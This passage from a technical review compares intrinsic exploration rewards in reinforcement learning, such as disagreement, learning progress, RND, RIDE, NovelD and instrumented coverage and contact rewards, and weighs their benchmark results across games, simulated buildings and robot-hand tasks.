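A reward based on disagreement between models should use the variance of their predictions rather than the variance of their errors. If one model predicts 0, another predicts 1 and the truth is 0.5, both have a squared error of 0.25, so the variance of the errors is zero even though the predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tried rewarding the variance of the errors and found that it did significantly worse. Rewarding disagreement also has a limitation, because models with the same architecture and similar data can make the same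 wrong prediction, and the agent then has no incentive to correct it.

The formula does not contain the next state, so the learner can compute the bonus for an action before the agent takes it. It can also calculate how a small change in the action would affect the bonus and adjust the policy accordingly, without estimating that effect by trial and error. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this approach to train a real robot arm, though only over short horizons, since predictions several steps ahead are hard to learn.

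### Information gain and learning progress

The methods so far reward what a model doesn't yet know. A learner can instead reward how much the model learns from an observation. Suppose the learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights of its forward model, which represents its belief about how the environment works. The information gain from a transition is the distance between the new belief and the old one:

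information gain = KL(belief after ‖ belief before)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is log(new probability/old probability) averaged over the new belief. It is zero if the observation leaves the belief unchanged. *VIME* (2016) uses the KL as a bonus for simulated control tasks. An exact calculation is impossible for a neural network, so the learner must approximate the belief. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) explains that the usual approximation gives each weight its own independent normal distribution and estimates the KL with one gradient step. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports considerably better exploration on three tasks after replacing VIME's model of uncertainty with a more refined one and keeping the same policy learner.

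Learning progress is a cheaper relative, the amount by which the model's error has fallen. The version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares the current model's error with the error that the model before its last update would be expected to make:

bonus = expected log error before the update − log error now

A second network, the error model, learns the expected error from a store of recent errors. If that expectation corresponds to a squared error of 0.2 and the current error is 0.1, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model already predicts 0.5 for a coin flip, both errors are 0.25 and the bonus is zero.

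*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that, under simplifying assumptions about noise, an idealised form of this bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. The paper calls the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but this claim is stronger than the result, which does not guarantee that a transition with a larger information gain earns a larger bonus.

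The table gives these quantities for the fair coin. The model predicts the average of the flips so far, and the ensemble is large. The information gain calculation starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and assumes an even split of heads and tails. Learning progress is the expected decrease in squared error, without the logarithm.

| Flips seen | Prediction error | Ensemble disagreement | Learning progress from one more flip | Information gain from one more flip |
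|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.0023 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.25025 | 0.00025 | 0.00000025 | 0.0005 |

Only the prediction error levels off above zero. Disagreement shrinks as 1/n, so its square root shrinks as 1/√n, like the standard count bonus. Learning progress shrinks roughly as 1/n² and soon becomes too small to distinguish from chance variation in the measured errors.

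### Costs and hidden choices

Disagreement uses a lot of memory. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that ICM used 2.21 million parameters to learn its features and 2.65 million for its forward model, while the disagreement ensemble used 26.47 million, more than five times ICM's total. RND uses two networks but trains only one. Learning progress requires a forward model, an error model and a store of past errors. VIME's approximation requires storing a mean and a spread for every weight.

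The formulas also leave out choices that can determine whether a method works at all. OpenAI reported that small details determined whether an RND agent never left the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* or could finish the level. Yuan and colleagues tested such details by keeping the PPO learner fixed and changing one setting of the bonus at a time, with ten random seeds and 10 million steps per run. They used *Super Mario Bros.* without its task reward and the larger MiniGrid DoorKey task with its sparse reward.

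The clearest result was that RND scored zero in *Mario* unless the learner subtracted a running mean from each observation and divided by a running standard deviation. The target network's weights never change, so it cannot adapt to badly scaled inputs, and its output may then carry very little information about them.

Other settings had less consistent effects. The best ones that Yuan and colleagues found for three of the bonuses were:

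| Bonus | Task | Observation scaling | Bonus scaling | Samples used to train the bonus's networks | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Mario | fixed | none | 100% | default |
| ICM | DoorKey | running | running | 100% | orthogonal |
| RND | Mario | running | none | 100% | orthogonal |
| RND | DoorKey | running | none | 50% | orthogonal |
| Disagreement | Mario | running | none | 50% | default |
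| Disagreement | DoorKey | fixed | min–max | 50% | default |

Orthogonal initial weights, which start each layer with its rows at right angles, reduced the variation between runs for most bonuses. Yuan and colleagues also write that almost all the bonuses fail without some form of scaling, but this appears to conflict with their own list, where four of these six best settings use none. Neither claim is safe to treat as a general rule.

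The share of samples used to train the predictor controls how fast the bonus fades. Yuan and colleagues tried 1, 10, 50 and 100 per cent and found that none was best overall. Earlier, when Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the data so that it would not learn faster and remove the bonus before the policy could use it.

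Such choices make published scores hard to compare. On the smaller DoorKey task, Yuan and colleagues obtained returns of 0.82 with RND and 0.83 with ICM, where an earlier study had reported 0 and 0.2. But they used a different learner, which returned 0.22 even without a bonus, compared with 0 in the earlier study. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the learner, though the comparison does not show how much.

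### Predictive curiosity for robots

Prediction error is still used as a reward when the aim is to train the model itself. In *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026), simulated robot arms choose their own movements to collect images for a vision model. The vision model compresses each camera image and reconstructs it, and a world model predicts the next compressed image from the current one and the robot's action. The policy receives no task reward, only a weighted sum of the vision model's reconstruction error and a bonus from the world model.

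The simplest bonus is the world model's raw error, e. This encouraged large, jerky movements, because large movements are harder to predict. Zarifis and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the usual error, b, for the current situation and action, and paid only for errors above it:

bonus = max(0, log e − log b)

After 10 million steps, they tested each vision model on the same 3,000 images of random robot positions:

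| Reward for the policy | Reconstruction error, compared with rewarding reconstruction error alone |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 25.9% higher |
| World model's error only | 3.7% lower |
| Reconstruction error plus raw world-model error | 6.8% lower |
| Reconstruction error plus adjusted world-model error | 14.5% lower |

Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 1.8 per cent of the mean with reconstruction error alone and 4.1 per cent with the adjusted bonus. The 14.5 per cent gain is well outside that range, but the 3.7 per cent gain may fall within it. When Zarifis and colleagues added objects to the scene, the agent with the adjusted bonus moved them more than 5 cm about 18 per cent more often than the agent without it. They did not test whether the better vision model helps a robot with a practical task.

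The adjusted bonus resembles learning progress with the sign reversed, because it rewards errors that are higher than expected rather than lower. Both are zero for the fair coin, whose error is always 0.25. They differ for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The best prediction is 0.9, which gives an error of 0.01 for heads, 0.81 for tails, and 0.09 on average. If b settles at that average, each tails gives a bonus of log 9, or about 2.2, and heads gives none because the formula cuts off negative values. The agent would receive an average of about 0.22 per flip indefinitely, even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

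## Rewards that read the environment's internals, compared with intrinsic ones

A designer who can read the environment's internals can check directly whether the agent has found something new, rather than infer it from a prediction error. An agent rewarded for reaching new floor space, for example, earns nothing by flipping a biased coin. But the designer has to decide which facts matter and write code to extract them, and some facts are available only in a simulator.

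### What designers instrument

The table gives a rule for each of the common kinds of reward, with what the code needs in order to apply it.

| What earns the reward | Rule | What the code needs |
|---|---|---|
| Newly seen map area | C(t+1) − C(t), where C is the mapped area | A depth camera and an estimate of the agent's position |
| New coordinates | A fixed amount for each position not yet visited | The true position, often from the game's memory |
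| Placed locations | A fixed amount the first time the agent comes near each marked point | The true floor plan and the true position |
| Objects reached | O(t+1) − O(t), where O is the number of different objects reached | Labels and positions for the objects |
| Subgoal events | wᵢ the first time event i happens | The variable that records each event, and a person's choice of events and weights |
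| Contact patterns | 1/√(N + 1) for a finger touching a region of an object, where N is the count for that pair | A model of the object's surface, its position and the contact forces |

A reward for map area requires the least knowledge of a particular environment. Chen, Gupta and Gupta (2019), in *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, used it to train simulated robots to explore houses. The robot carries a depth camera, which measures the distance to every visible surface. The code combines these distances with an estimate of the robot's position to draw a floor map, and C(t) is the total area that the map marks as either passable or blocked at step t. The full reward also includes a penalty for collisions:

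reward = a × [C(t+1) − C(t)] − b × bump

Here a and b are weights, and bump is 1 if the robot's last move caused a collision and 0 otherwise. If a look through a doorway adds 3 square metres to the mapped area, the agent receives 3a. Over an episode, the changes in C add up to the area mapped since the start, so the agent gains nothing by looking at the same room twice. This holds only while the position estimate is accurate. If it drifts, the code can draw an old wall in a new place and count it as new area.

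Chen and colleagues call this reward intrinsic because it needs only the robot's own sensors and knowledge of how each action moves the robot. In their main experiments, however, the position estimate was identical to the simulator's true coordinates. A real robot's wheels slip, so its position estimate would be only approximate.

Contact patterns need much more. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Contact Coverage-Guided Exploration for General-Purpose Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a reward that would suit many tasks for a robot hand. Their code divides the surface of an object into regions and keeps a count for every pairing of a finger with a region. It registers a contact when a marked point on the finger is within half a centimetre of the surface and the force there exceeds 0.01 newtons. The reward for a step is the average over fingers of:

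contact × 1/√(N + 1)

where contact is 1 or 0 and N is the count for that finger and region. This is the usual count bonus, applied to pairs of fingers and regions instead of states, and the counts last for all of training.

This rule gives no guidance before the hand touches anything, so Liu and colleagues add a second reward for approaching. It sums over points on the object's surface, giving more weight to regions the finger has seldom touched and less to distant points. The code ignores points that face away from the finger and, in cluttered scenes, points behind an obstacle. For both rewards, the agent receives only the amount by which the current value exceeds the highest value so far in the episode, so it cannot keep collecting reward by holding one grip. If the contact reward goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and back to 0.25, the agent receives 0.25, 0.25 and then nothing, before scaling.

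Chen and colleagues computed their reward from the agent's estimated position. But when they tested an agent, they redrew the map using its true position and reported the area, so errors in the agent's estimate cannot inflate the measured coverage.

### Coverage and curiosity in unseen houses

Chen and colleagues trained their agents in 20 simulated houses and tested them in 20 others. The main agents first imitated 693 recorded routes that people had taken while looking for answers to questions about a house, then trained with PPO for 3.2 million steps with no task reward. The curiosity agent's reward was the error of a forward model that predicted features from a fixed, pretrained image network.

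With exact positions, measured coverage ranked the methods in this order, from worst to best:

1. Random actions.
2. The curiosity reward.
3. Driving straight and turning by a random amount after each collision, a strategy many robot vacuum cleaners use.
4. The coverage reward, with a policy that sees only colour images.
5. The coverage reward, with a policy that sees colour images and the map.
6. Frontier-based exploration, which involves no learning and repeatedly plans a path to a point in unmapped space.

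The curiosity agent may have done poorly partly because its training was short. Kayal and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million frames on much simpler grid worlds. The experiment still shows that an agent can learn to explore from the coverage reward with little training.

Frontier-based exploration had the advantage of a perfect map. When Chen and colleagues added errors to the position estimate, its coverage fell rapidly, and at an error level of 4 per cent the agent trained on coverage had already overtaken it. Frontier-based exploration also did badly when the simulator displayed doors that the robot could drive through, because the mapping code treated them as walls. The trained agent lost little, because it had seen people go through doors, had gone through them itself in earlier attempts, and could recognise them in the colour image.

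### The 3D-building benchmark

Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2020), in *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, compared more kinds of reward with the policy network, the learner and the buildings held fixed. They used four:

- **Curiosity** rewards the error of a forward model.
- **Novelty** rewards positions on the floor that the agent has seldom visited.
- **Coverage** rewards the area that the agent sees.
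- **Reconstruction** rewards views that help a model predict what the agent would see from other places in the building.

Every agent had a colour and depth camera, a bump sensor and an odometer, which tracks its position. The policy also received a map built from the depth images and the odometer. In the main experiments the odometer was exact, so the novelty reward was based on a count of true positions. Other researchers use pseudo-counts and hash codes to estimate novelty from images. The coverage reward requires depth as well as position, and the reconstruction reward requires the location of each view. The curiosity reward also used some of this information, because its forward model predicted features that included the map. The benchmark therefore compares four uses of good spatial information and includes no reward computed from images alone.

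The two collections of buildings differ greatly in size. The Active Vision Dataset has 15 small, cluttered homes and offices with an average of 9.7 square metres of floor to move in, while Matterport3D has 90 buildings with an average of 516. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested agents in buildings they had not trained in, for 200 steps in the small ones and 500 in the large ones. They scored the area visited, the objects and landmarks found, and performance on three later tasks. The overall rankings were:

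| Buildings | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Vision (small) | coverage | reconstruction | novelty | curiosity |
| Matterport3D (large) | novelty | coverage | reconstruction | curiosity |

In the large buildings, coverage only matched or slightly beat reconstruction. The next table gives the area visited there, scaled so that the best scripted explorer with access to the building's layout scores 1. The last column gives the results of testing with an exact map from the simulator instead of the one made from depth images.

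| Method | Map from depth images | Exact map |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| Frontier-based exploration | 0.579 | 0.748 |
| Coverage | 0.522 | 0.508 |
| Reconstruction | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| Imitation of a scripted explorer | 0.452 | 0.386 |
| Curiosity | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give two reasons why coverage lost its lead. The first is that coverage rewards good viewpoints, while novelty treats all positions alike. Rewarding viewpoints helps more in cluttered rooms, where how much the agent sees depends heavily on where it stands and looks, than in Matterport3D, where the rooms are mostly large and open. The second reason is that coverage gives a sparser reward. In its original form, an agent crossing a room it has already seen gets no reward until it reaches the next one, whereas a count of positions rewards it for each new patch of floor along the way.

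They had already tried to correct this with a smoother coverage reward, which still rewards the agent for seeing an area again, but less each time. The results above use this version. In a separate comparison of the two coverage rewards, smoothing raised the area score from 0.54 to 0.58 in the large buildings and from 0.85 to 0.88 in the small ones. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.06 in the large buildings, so the improvement there could be chance.

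An earlier version of the study rewarded agents for covering floor area, objects, landmarks or randomly chosen views. In the small buildings, an agent trained to cover one of these generally did better than most others when scored on the same thing. Coverage scores therefore favour agents rewarded for coverage, and a fair comparison needs other scores too. Rewarding random views worked best in the small buildings, but the rewards for random views and landmarks both did poorly in the large ones, where such views are far apart.

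The ranking was less clear on the later tasks. In one of them, the agent returned to its starting point and a standard planner used the map from its exploration to reach a given destination. The rewards differed less on this task, and agents that had only imitated a scripted explorer did nearly as well as the rest. A planner benefits from knowing about dead ends and obstacles on possible routes, and none of the four rewards gives extra credit for finding them.

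Curiosity ranked last in both collections, but these environments put it at a disadvantage. Its forward model has to predict what the agent will see next, which is hard when most of the building is out of view. The curiosity agent learned nothing useful in Matterport3D with features from single images, but it did considerably better with features from the policy's memory. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that curiosity benefits from many parallel copies of the environment, which required too much computation to run with buildings this detailed.

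### Domain knowledge in two video games

An older comparison on *Montezuma's Revenge*, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues in 2019, varied the knowledge used in the search rather than the reward. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of situations the agent has reached, picks one, restores the game to that moment and explores from there with random actions. The archive prevents detachment, in which an agent led by a bonus leaves a promising area and never returns. A later stage trains a policy to reproduce the best routes even when the game is made less predictable.

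Go-Explore's archive stores one entry for each group of similar situations, so the grouping determines what counts as progress. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore shrank each screen to a tiny greyscale image and put identical images in the same group. With domain knowledge, it grouped situations by the character's approximate position, the room, the level and the keys the character held. The mean score was over 43,000 without domain knowledge and over 650,000 with it, about fifteen times as high.

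Hand-written code worked out the position and the other facts from the screen, so this version didn't need to read them from the game's memory. The domain knowledge was in the choice to use these facts and ignore the rest of the image. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the grouping, because the version with domain knowledge also used that knowledge to decide which situations to return to. Both versions relied on restoring saved states, which requires simulator access that a robot in a real building doesn't have.

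Peter Whidden's code for *Pokémon Red*, first released in 2023, made a similar switch from screens to coordinates. The original version stored past screens and rewarded the agent for any screen that differed enough from all of them. The second version rewards new coordinates instead. Whidden reports faster training, lower memory use and progress as far as Cerulean City, the game's third city with a gym. The savings are plausible, since looking up a coordinate in a table takes far less computation than comparing an image with thousands of others. The further progress is harder to credit to the new bonus, because the second version also made other changes, such as showing the policy a map of where it has been.

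### Contact coverage on a robot hand

Liu and colleagues tested the contact reward on four kinds of simulated task. In singulation, the hand pulls one book from a tightly packed shelf. In retrieval, it gets a cube out of a box that is too tight for its fingers to fit around the cube, so it has to slide the cube up the walls. In the third task it turns an object to a given orientation, and in the fourth two hands open a lid. All methods used PPO with the same policy network, observations and amount of training.

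The comparison included three other exploration rewards. The first is based on visit counts for hash codes learned from the state. The second, haptic curiosity, rewards errors in predicting touch signals. The third applies random network distillation to the distance between hand and object. The table gives success rates averaged over five seeds.

| Added reward | Singulation | Retrieval | Turning | Two hands | Average |
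|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (task reward only) | 77% | 0% | 79% | 92% | 62% |
| Hash-code counts | 77% | 0% | 81% | 90% | 62% |
| Haptic curiosity | 68% | 0% | 80% | 85% | 58% |
| RND on distance | 91% | 0% | 78% | 89% | 65% |
| Contact coverage | 94% | 88% | 88% | 95% | 91% |

Most of contact coverage's 26-point lead over the next best method comes from retrieval, the only task that no other method could solve. On the other three tasks, contact coverage averages 92 per cent and random network distillation 86 per cent. Contact coverage also reached a 70 per cent success rate in the fewest steps on all four tasks.

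The retrieval result depends on the size of the reward. Liu and colleagues tried five weights on that task. The success rate was 17 per cent at a quarter of the chosen weight, 52 per cent at half, 88 per cent at the chosen weight, 89 per cent at double and 45 per cent at four times. They applied the same reward scale to all the methods. They report that the other exploration rewards responded similarly to scale, but a separate search for each could still have found better settings.

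Adding an exploration reward can lower the success rate. On a simpler task, picking up a camera, a mug or a drill, the average success rate was 68 per cent with the task reward alone, 58 per cent with random network distillation on distance and 79 per cent with contact coverage. An agent can find new distances by waving its hand in the air, which works against the steady contact that a grasp requires. When the hand faced down and had to turn a model mouse without dropping it, the success rate was lower with contact coverage (76 per cent) than with the task reward alone (80 per cent).

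For tests on a real robot arm and hand, Liu and colleagues trained a second policy to copy the first from camera and joint data. The robot had to free an object on a shelf, then grasp it and carry it to a target. Over 30 trials for each policy, the robot freed the object in 77 per cent of trials with contact coverage and 37 per cent with the task reward alone. It completed the whole task in 33 per cent and 3 per cent of trials, respectively. Thirty trials are enough to show that these two policies differ, but they are weaker evidence about the rewards, because singulation results with the task reward alone had a standard deviation of 33 points between seeds in simulation. The researchers did not test the other exploration rewards on the real robot. For turning objects, they only replayed action sequences from the simulator on the real hand.

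### Extra information or a better formula

A clean test would compute the same reward formula once from the agent's observations and once from the environment's internals, and change nothing else. None of these studies did exactly that, but some varied the information or the formula separately, which gives a rough idea of how much each contributes.

Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the agent's position estimates. With 10 per cent error only during testing, the agent covered 117.4 square metres. When the same error also affected the map and the reward during training, it covered 98.9 square metres, a 16 per cent drop that they call minor. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran a similar test with 15 per cent error and found that the coverage reward still worked well but most of the learned methods got worse. Accurate positions help, but a reward based on rough ones can still teach an agent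 to explore.

More instrumentation can also make a reward worse. Chen and colleagues compared their coverage reward with a reward for reaching locations spread evenly over the floor, at one or four per square metre. Placing these locations required the true floor plan, yet agents trained this way covered less area. This is probably because an agent can earn the coverage reward by looking into a room but has to walk around it to earn the other. The test favoured the coverage reward, since agents were scored on the area they saw, which is what that reward measures.

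The results for robot hands support the same conclusion. Haptic curiosity uses touch signals that are more detailed than yes-or-no contact, and it had the lowest average of all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sudden spikes in the forces, which make the forces hard to predict. Reducing the raw data to a small table of fingers and surface regions helped.

How the learner divides up that table also matters. Liu and colleagues keep separate counts for different arrangements of the object and its goal, which they group with a learned hash code. In a small test task, an agent pushes a box to the middle of a wall from either end. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time with one set of counts for both cases and every time with separate counts. With a single set, contacts the agent made in one case lowered its reward for trying them in the other, where they were needed.

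In these comparisons, exact data seems to matter less than a good choice of what to count. Go-Explore's large gain came from facts that were already visible on the screen, and success in Henaff and colleagues' rooms task depended on whether the bonus counted positions or messages. Much of what designers add by instrumenting an environment may therefore be their judgement about which differences are important. The internals make that judgement easy to apply, because a coordinate or an event flag leaves out the irrelevant detail in an image. For the retrieval task, it is unclear how much of the 88 per cent would remain without the simulator's data, because none of these studies computed the same contact counts from real touch sensors.

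### The costs of instrumentation

The most obvious drawback of rewards that read the environment's internals is that they take work that does not carry over to other environments. A list of memory addresses for *Pokémon Red* is useless in another game. Rewards for objects need someone to label the objects, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues preferred area visited for some of their tests. The contact reward is more general but still needs a surface model of each object and a set of marked points on each hand. The points do not have to be chosen precisely, since moving them by up to 2 centimetres left the success rate on retrieval almost unchanged.

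A simulator may also lack information the designer wants. The one Liu and colleagues used can't report which point on a finger is touching which object, so they had to infer contacts from distance and force. Maps can also contain errors. The mapping code in the 3D-building benchmark used height to decide where the agent could stand, so it could label the surface of a swimming pool as floor.

Deployment is easier if only the reward uses the internals, because the reward is needed only for training. Chen and colleagues trained with depth and position and still produced a policy that explores from colour images alone. Frontier-based exploration plans from the map, so it needs the map at deployment too. The hand policies in the contact experiments took the object's exact state as an input, which a real robot does not have. Liu and colleagues therefore had to collect 1,000 successful simulated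 runs, train a second policy to imitate them, and use two depth cameras and an image segmentation model to locate the target object.

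## Whether an exploration reward carries over to new environments

A designer has to rewrite instrumentation for each new environment, or at least for each family of similar ones, while a visit count or a prediction error needs only observations. Intrinsic rewards therefore seem better suited to changing environments, but how much they help depends on what has to carry over: the formula for the reward, its tuned settings (such as the weight β and the size of the bonus's networks), or the policy an agent learned with it.

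An intrinsic reward formula may run in a new environment without leading to useful exploration there, and both intrinsic and designer-specified rewards may need retuning. A trained policy can run without the reward, so its success in a new environment is only indirect evidence about the reward used to train it.

### Curiosity across many games

Burda and colleagues tested how widely one formula works in their *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They trained agents in 54 environments, including the Atari games, using only a prediction-error bonus and no task reward. Many agents improved their game scores anyway. Games often show new scenes to a player who makes progress and send a player who dies back to a familiar start, so curiosity and score tend to go together. Features from a fixed random network were good enough in many games, but learned features appeared to carry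 over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

Taiga and colleagues later tested whether such bonuses improve on simpler exploration when the task reward is available. They trained one learner, Rainbow, with each of several bonuses, including pseudo-counts, ICM and RND, on the whole Atari suite. The bonuses raised scores on a few hard games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, but not across the suite as a whole. On games that are easy to explore, they often did worse than ε-greedy. The two studies are compatible because a bonus can produce progress by itself and still add nothing when the agent easily finds the task reward.

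### New layouts in every episode

An Atari game starts from much the same situation every time, but a procedurally generated environment draws a new layout for each episode, and lifetime visit counts then fail in one of two ways. If the learner counts complete states, including the layout, almost every state is new and counting fails as it does on raw images. If it counts only the agent's current view, the same views of walls and doors recur in maze after maze. After a million sightings of a closed door, a bonus of 1/√n is only 0.001 for the next sighting, whether or not the agent has already explored behind that door in the current maze.

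In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) measured the effect in mazes of ten connected rooms. They trained agents on the bonus alone for 50 million frames, with 200 steps per episode. The table gives the furthest room each agent reached. RIDE is also the name of their own bonus, explained below.

| Bonus | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10th | 10th |
| Visit counts | 9th | 4th |
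| RND | 9th | 3rd |
| ICM | 6th | 2nd |

Random actions did not get the agent out of the first room, even in the fixed maze, so the three older bonuses did produce exploration. However, much of it depended on the agent seeing the same maze again.

A task with a fixed layout can also look harder to explore than it is. On a MiniGrid task with locked doors and hidden keys, agents with visit-count or RND bonuses failed when the maze changed every episode but succeeded when it stayed the same. An agent with no bonus also succeeded on the fixed maze, so success there is poor evidence that any of the bonuses help.

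Varying the layout sometimes makes exploration easier. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on one maze from the Procgen benchmark and on a set of 200. Without an exploration bonus, the agent never found the goal in the single maze. It reached the goal about half the time in the set of 200, and adding bonuses there gave no significant advantage. In some of the 200 mazes, the goal is near the start, so an agent can find its first rewards by chance and learn from them.

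### RIDE

Raileanu and Rocktäschel's response was to reward the agent for changing its surroundings. RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, uses the same kind of learned features φ as ICM, but it measures how far they move in one step instead of how badly a model predicts them:

bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and N is the number of times the agent has visited s′ in the current episode, including this visit. If opening a door changes the features by 0.6, the agent receives 0.6 the first time it reaches the resulting state in an episode and 0.3 the fourth time. The numerator does not shrink just because the agent has opened doors in thousands of earlier mazes, and the visit count in the denominator resets each episode.

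The divisor is meant to stop agents from collecting reward by going back and forth between two states with very different features. Agents trained without it did this and visited at most about ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 for agents trained with it in the same twelve-room task. The policy also does not share φ's features, because an agent that could train φ to increase its reward might push the features of different states apart without doing anything in the environment.

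After training on mazes with seven small rooms, RIDE gave an average reward of 0.049 for opening a door and 0.018 for moving forward, a ratio of 2.7. RND's ratio was 1.2, and ICM gave about the same reward for both. In the hardest room task, with twelve large rooms, the RIDE agent reached the goal in the last room within 100 million frames. The agent rewarded using visit counts had explored about half of the maze by then, and the RND and ICM agents were still in the first two rooms.

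### NovelD

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD*, reward the agent for crossing from familiar ground into unfamiliar ground. Their bonus starts from a measure of lifetime novelty, for which they use the RND error:

bonus = max(novelty(s′) − α × novelty(s), 0)

The agent receives this reward only on its first visit to s′ in the episode. An α of 0.5 worked best in the tests.

They give an example with two routes of six states. The first stays in partly explored territory, with novelties of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The second passes through well-known states to somewhere new, with novelties of 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. A bonus equal to novelty totals 3.5 for the first route and 3.4 for the second, so the agent slightly prefers the first. With α = 1, NovelD gives 0 for the first and 1.9 for the second. With α = 0.5, the totals are 1.0 and 2.1, so the agent still prefers the second.

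NovelD solved every standard MiniGrid task that Zhang and colleagues tried within 120 million steps, while RIDE, RND, ICM and another recent method earned no reward on half of them. In the largest maze, the agent had to move balls that blocked locked doors and find keys inside boxes, with no task reward for either. On a fixed map of seven rooms, the NovelD agent visited every room within 4.6 million steps, while the RND agent had not got past the fifth room after 9.8 million.

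Zhang and colleagues object that RIDE's bonus never disappears, since opening a door always changes the features, so the final policy may not be the best one for the task. NovelD's bonus fades as lifetime novelty falls. This helps once the agent can do the task, but it would hurt if every kind of view became familiar before the agent had found the task reward. The MiniGrid results suggest that the bonus lasted long enough in those environments.

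### How much the episodic rule contributes

RIDE and NovelD each combine a new bonus with a rule that depends on visits within the episode, but the original comparisons mostly set them against bonuses without such a rule. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to test four bonuses with and without these rules. They left each bonus unchanged, divided it by the square root of the state's visit count in the episode, as RIDE does, or gave it only on the first visit in an episode, as NovelD does.

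The table shows two of their five MiniGrid tasks. In KeyCorridor, the agent finds a key in a side room and uses it to reach a ball behind a locked door. ObstructedMaze is the task with hidden keys mentioned above. Each figure is the number of frames, in millions, that the agent took to reach the best achievable average return.

| Bonus | KeyCorridor, no rule | Divided by √N | First visit only | ObstructedMaze, no rule | Divided by √N | First visit only |
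|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | over 30 | 3.99 | 1.97 | over 50 | 33.17 | 45.26 |
| RND | 10.83 | 4.31 | 4.78 | over 50 | 18.54 | 21.19 |
| ICM | 8.02 | 5.32 | 4.72 | 34.04 | 19.05 | 20.74 |
| RIDE | 11.44 | 6.63 | 5.13 | 39.68 | 30.88 | 32.14 |

Each rule helped every bonus on both tasks. With the same rule, RND and ICM were faster than RIDE in all four comparisons, which suggests that much of RIDE's original lead came from the divisor. On other tasks, though, ICM divided by √N failed on a maze of seven larger rooms that RIDE solved, and visit counts with the first-visit rule failed on a maze of ten small rooms. Each figure comes from only three runs, so small differences mean little.

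The episodic rule needs to be combined with a useful bonus. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the change in features and rewarded episodic counts alone, the agent solved none of the tasks they tested. An agent rewarded with a lifetime count multiplied by an episodic rule solved both tasks in the table. This reward encourages the agent to prefer rare observations to common ones and discourages it from returning to them in the same episode.

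### When to use episodic or lifetime bonuses

According to Henaff and colleagues, the choice between lifetime and episodic bonuses depends on how much structure the episodes share. Lifetime bonuses do well when episodes have a lot in common, as in their fixed corridors, where a record of which corridor the agent has already tried remains useful in the next episode. When episodes share little, episodic bonuses do better because a record of positions in old maps doesn't help in a new one.

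How much episodes have in common depends on what the learner counts. In the MiniHack test, lifetime counts worked for messages but failed for positions because a message means the same thing on every map, while the same coordinates can be a corridor on one map and a wall on the next.

A designer may not know in advance how similar the episodes will be, so Henaff and colleagues also tried combining the two types of bonus and found the combination more robust. Yuan and colleagues tested combinations on *Super Mario Bros.* with a randomly chosen level in each episode. They trained the agents without the task reward and used it only to score them. RIDE and E3B, which both include an episodic part, were the best single bonuses, and the two together did best overall. RND and ICM also improved when combined with other bonuses.

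### Retuning the settings

A bonus formula that works in a new environment may still need a different weight, β. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried seven values of β for each bonus. They chose 0.005 for visit counts and 0.1 for RND and ICM in every environment, but for RIDE they used 0.1 on four MiniGrid tasks and 0.5 on four others, most of which were larger. A search over β gives little information about which value is best in tasks where the agent never finds the reward, so the single value for each older bonus doesn't show that these bonuses transfer more easily.

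Andres and colleagues instead tuned β on one easy maze and reused it on the other four tasks, so the table above also tests transfer. RIDE solved all five tasks with β = 0.05, half the smallest weight in the original experiments. A weight tuned on one MiniGrid task can clearly be good enough for others, but it is hard to say what the best weight would be elsewhere because the two studies used different learners.

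The other settings Andres and colleagues tried were less reliable. One schedule lowered β whenever the agent's intrinsic return fell below its average so far in training. This cut RND's time on KeyCorridor from 10.8 million to 6.0 million frames, but it made RIDE fail on the maze with seven larger rooms, which RIDE had solved in 4.0 million frames with a fixed β. They suspected that very high returns early in training had distorted the average. When they averaged over only the latest 1,000 batches of experience, RIDE solved the maze in 3.9 million frames.

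Network size had a similar effect. Shrinking the networks for RIDE's bonus from 56,000 parameters to about 39,000 made learning faster on the two easiest mazes, but the agent no longer solved ObstructedMaze or the maze with larger rooms. Someone who chose the network size on an easy task would have picked the version that failed on the hard ones.

One choice did carry over in Yuan and colleagues' maze experiments. Estimating future task rewards and future bonuses separately worked better than estimating only their sum, both in the single maze and in the set of 200.

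### A reward found by search

Metoyer's November 2026 preprint tests transfer more directly by selecting a reward on two tasks and using it on a third. The reward covers the same four events in every MiniGrid task: new views, pickups, drops, and toggles of doors or boxes. The code that detects these events works across MiniGrid but would need rewriting for another family of environments.

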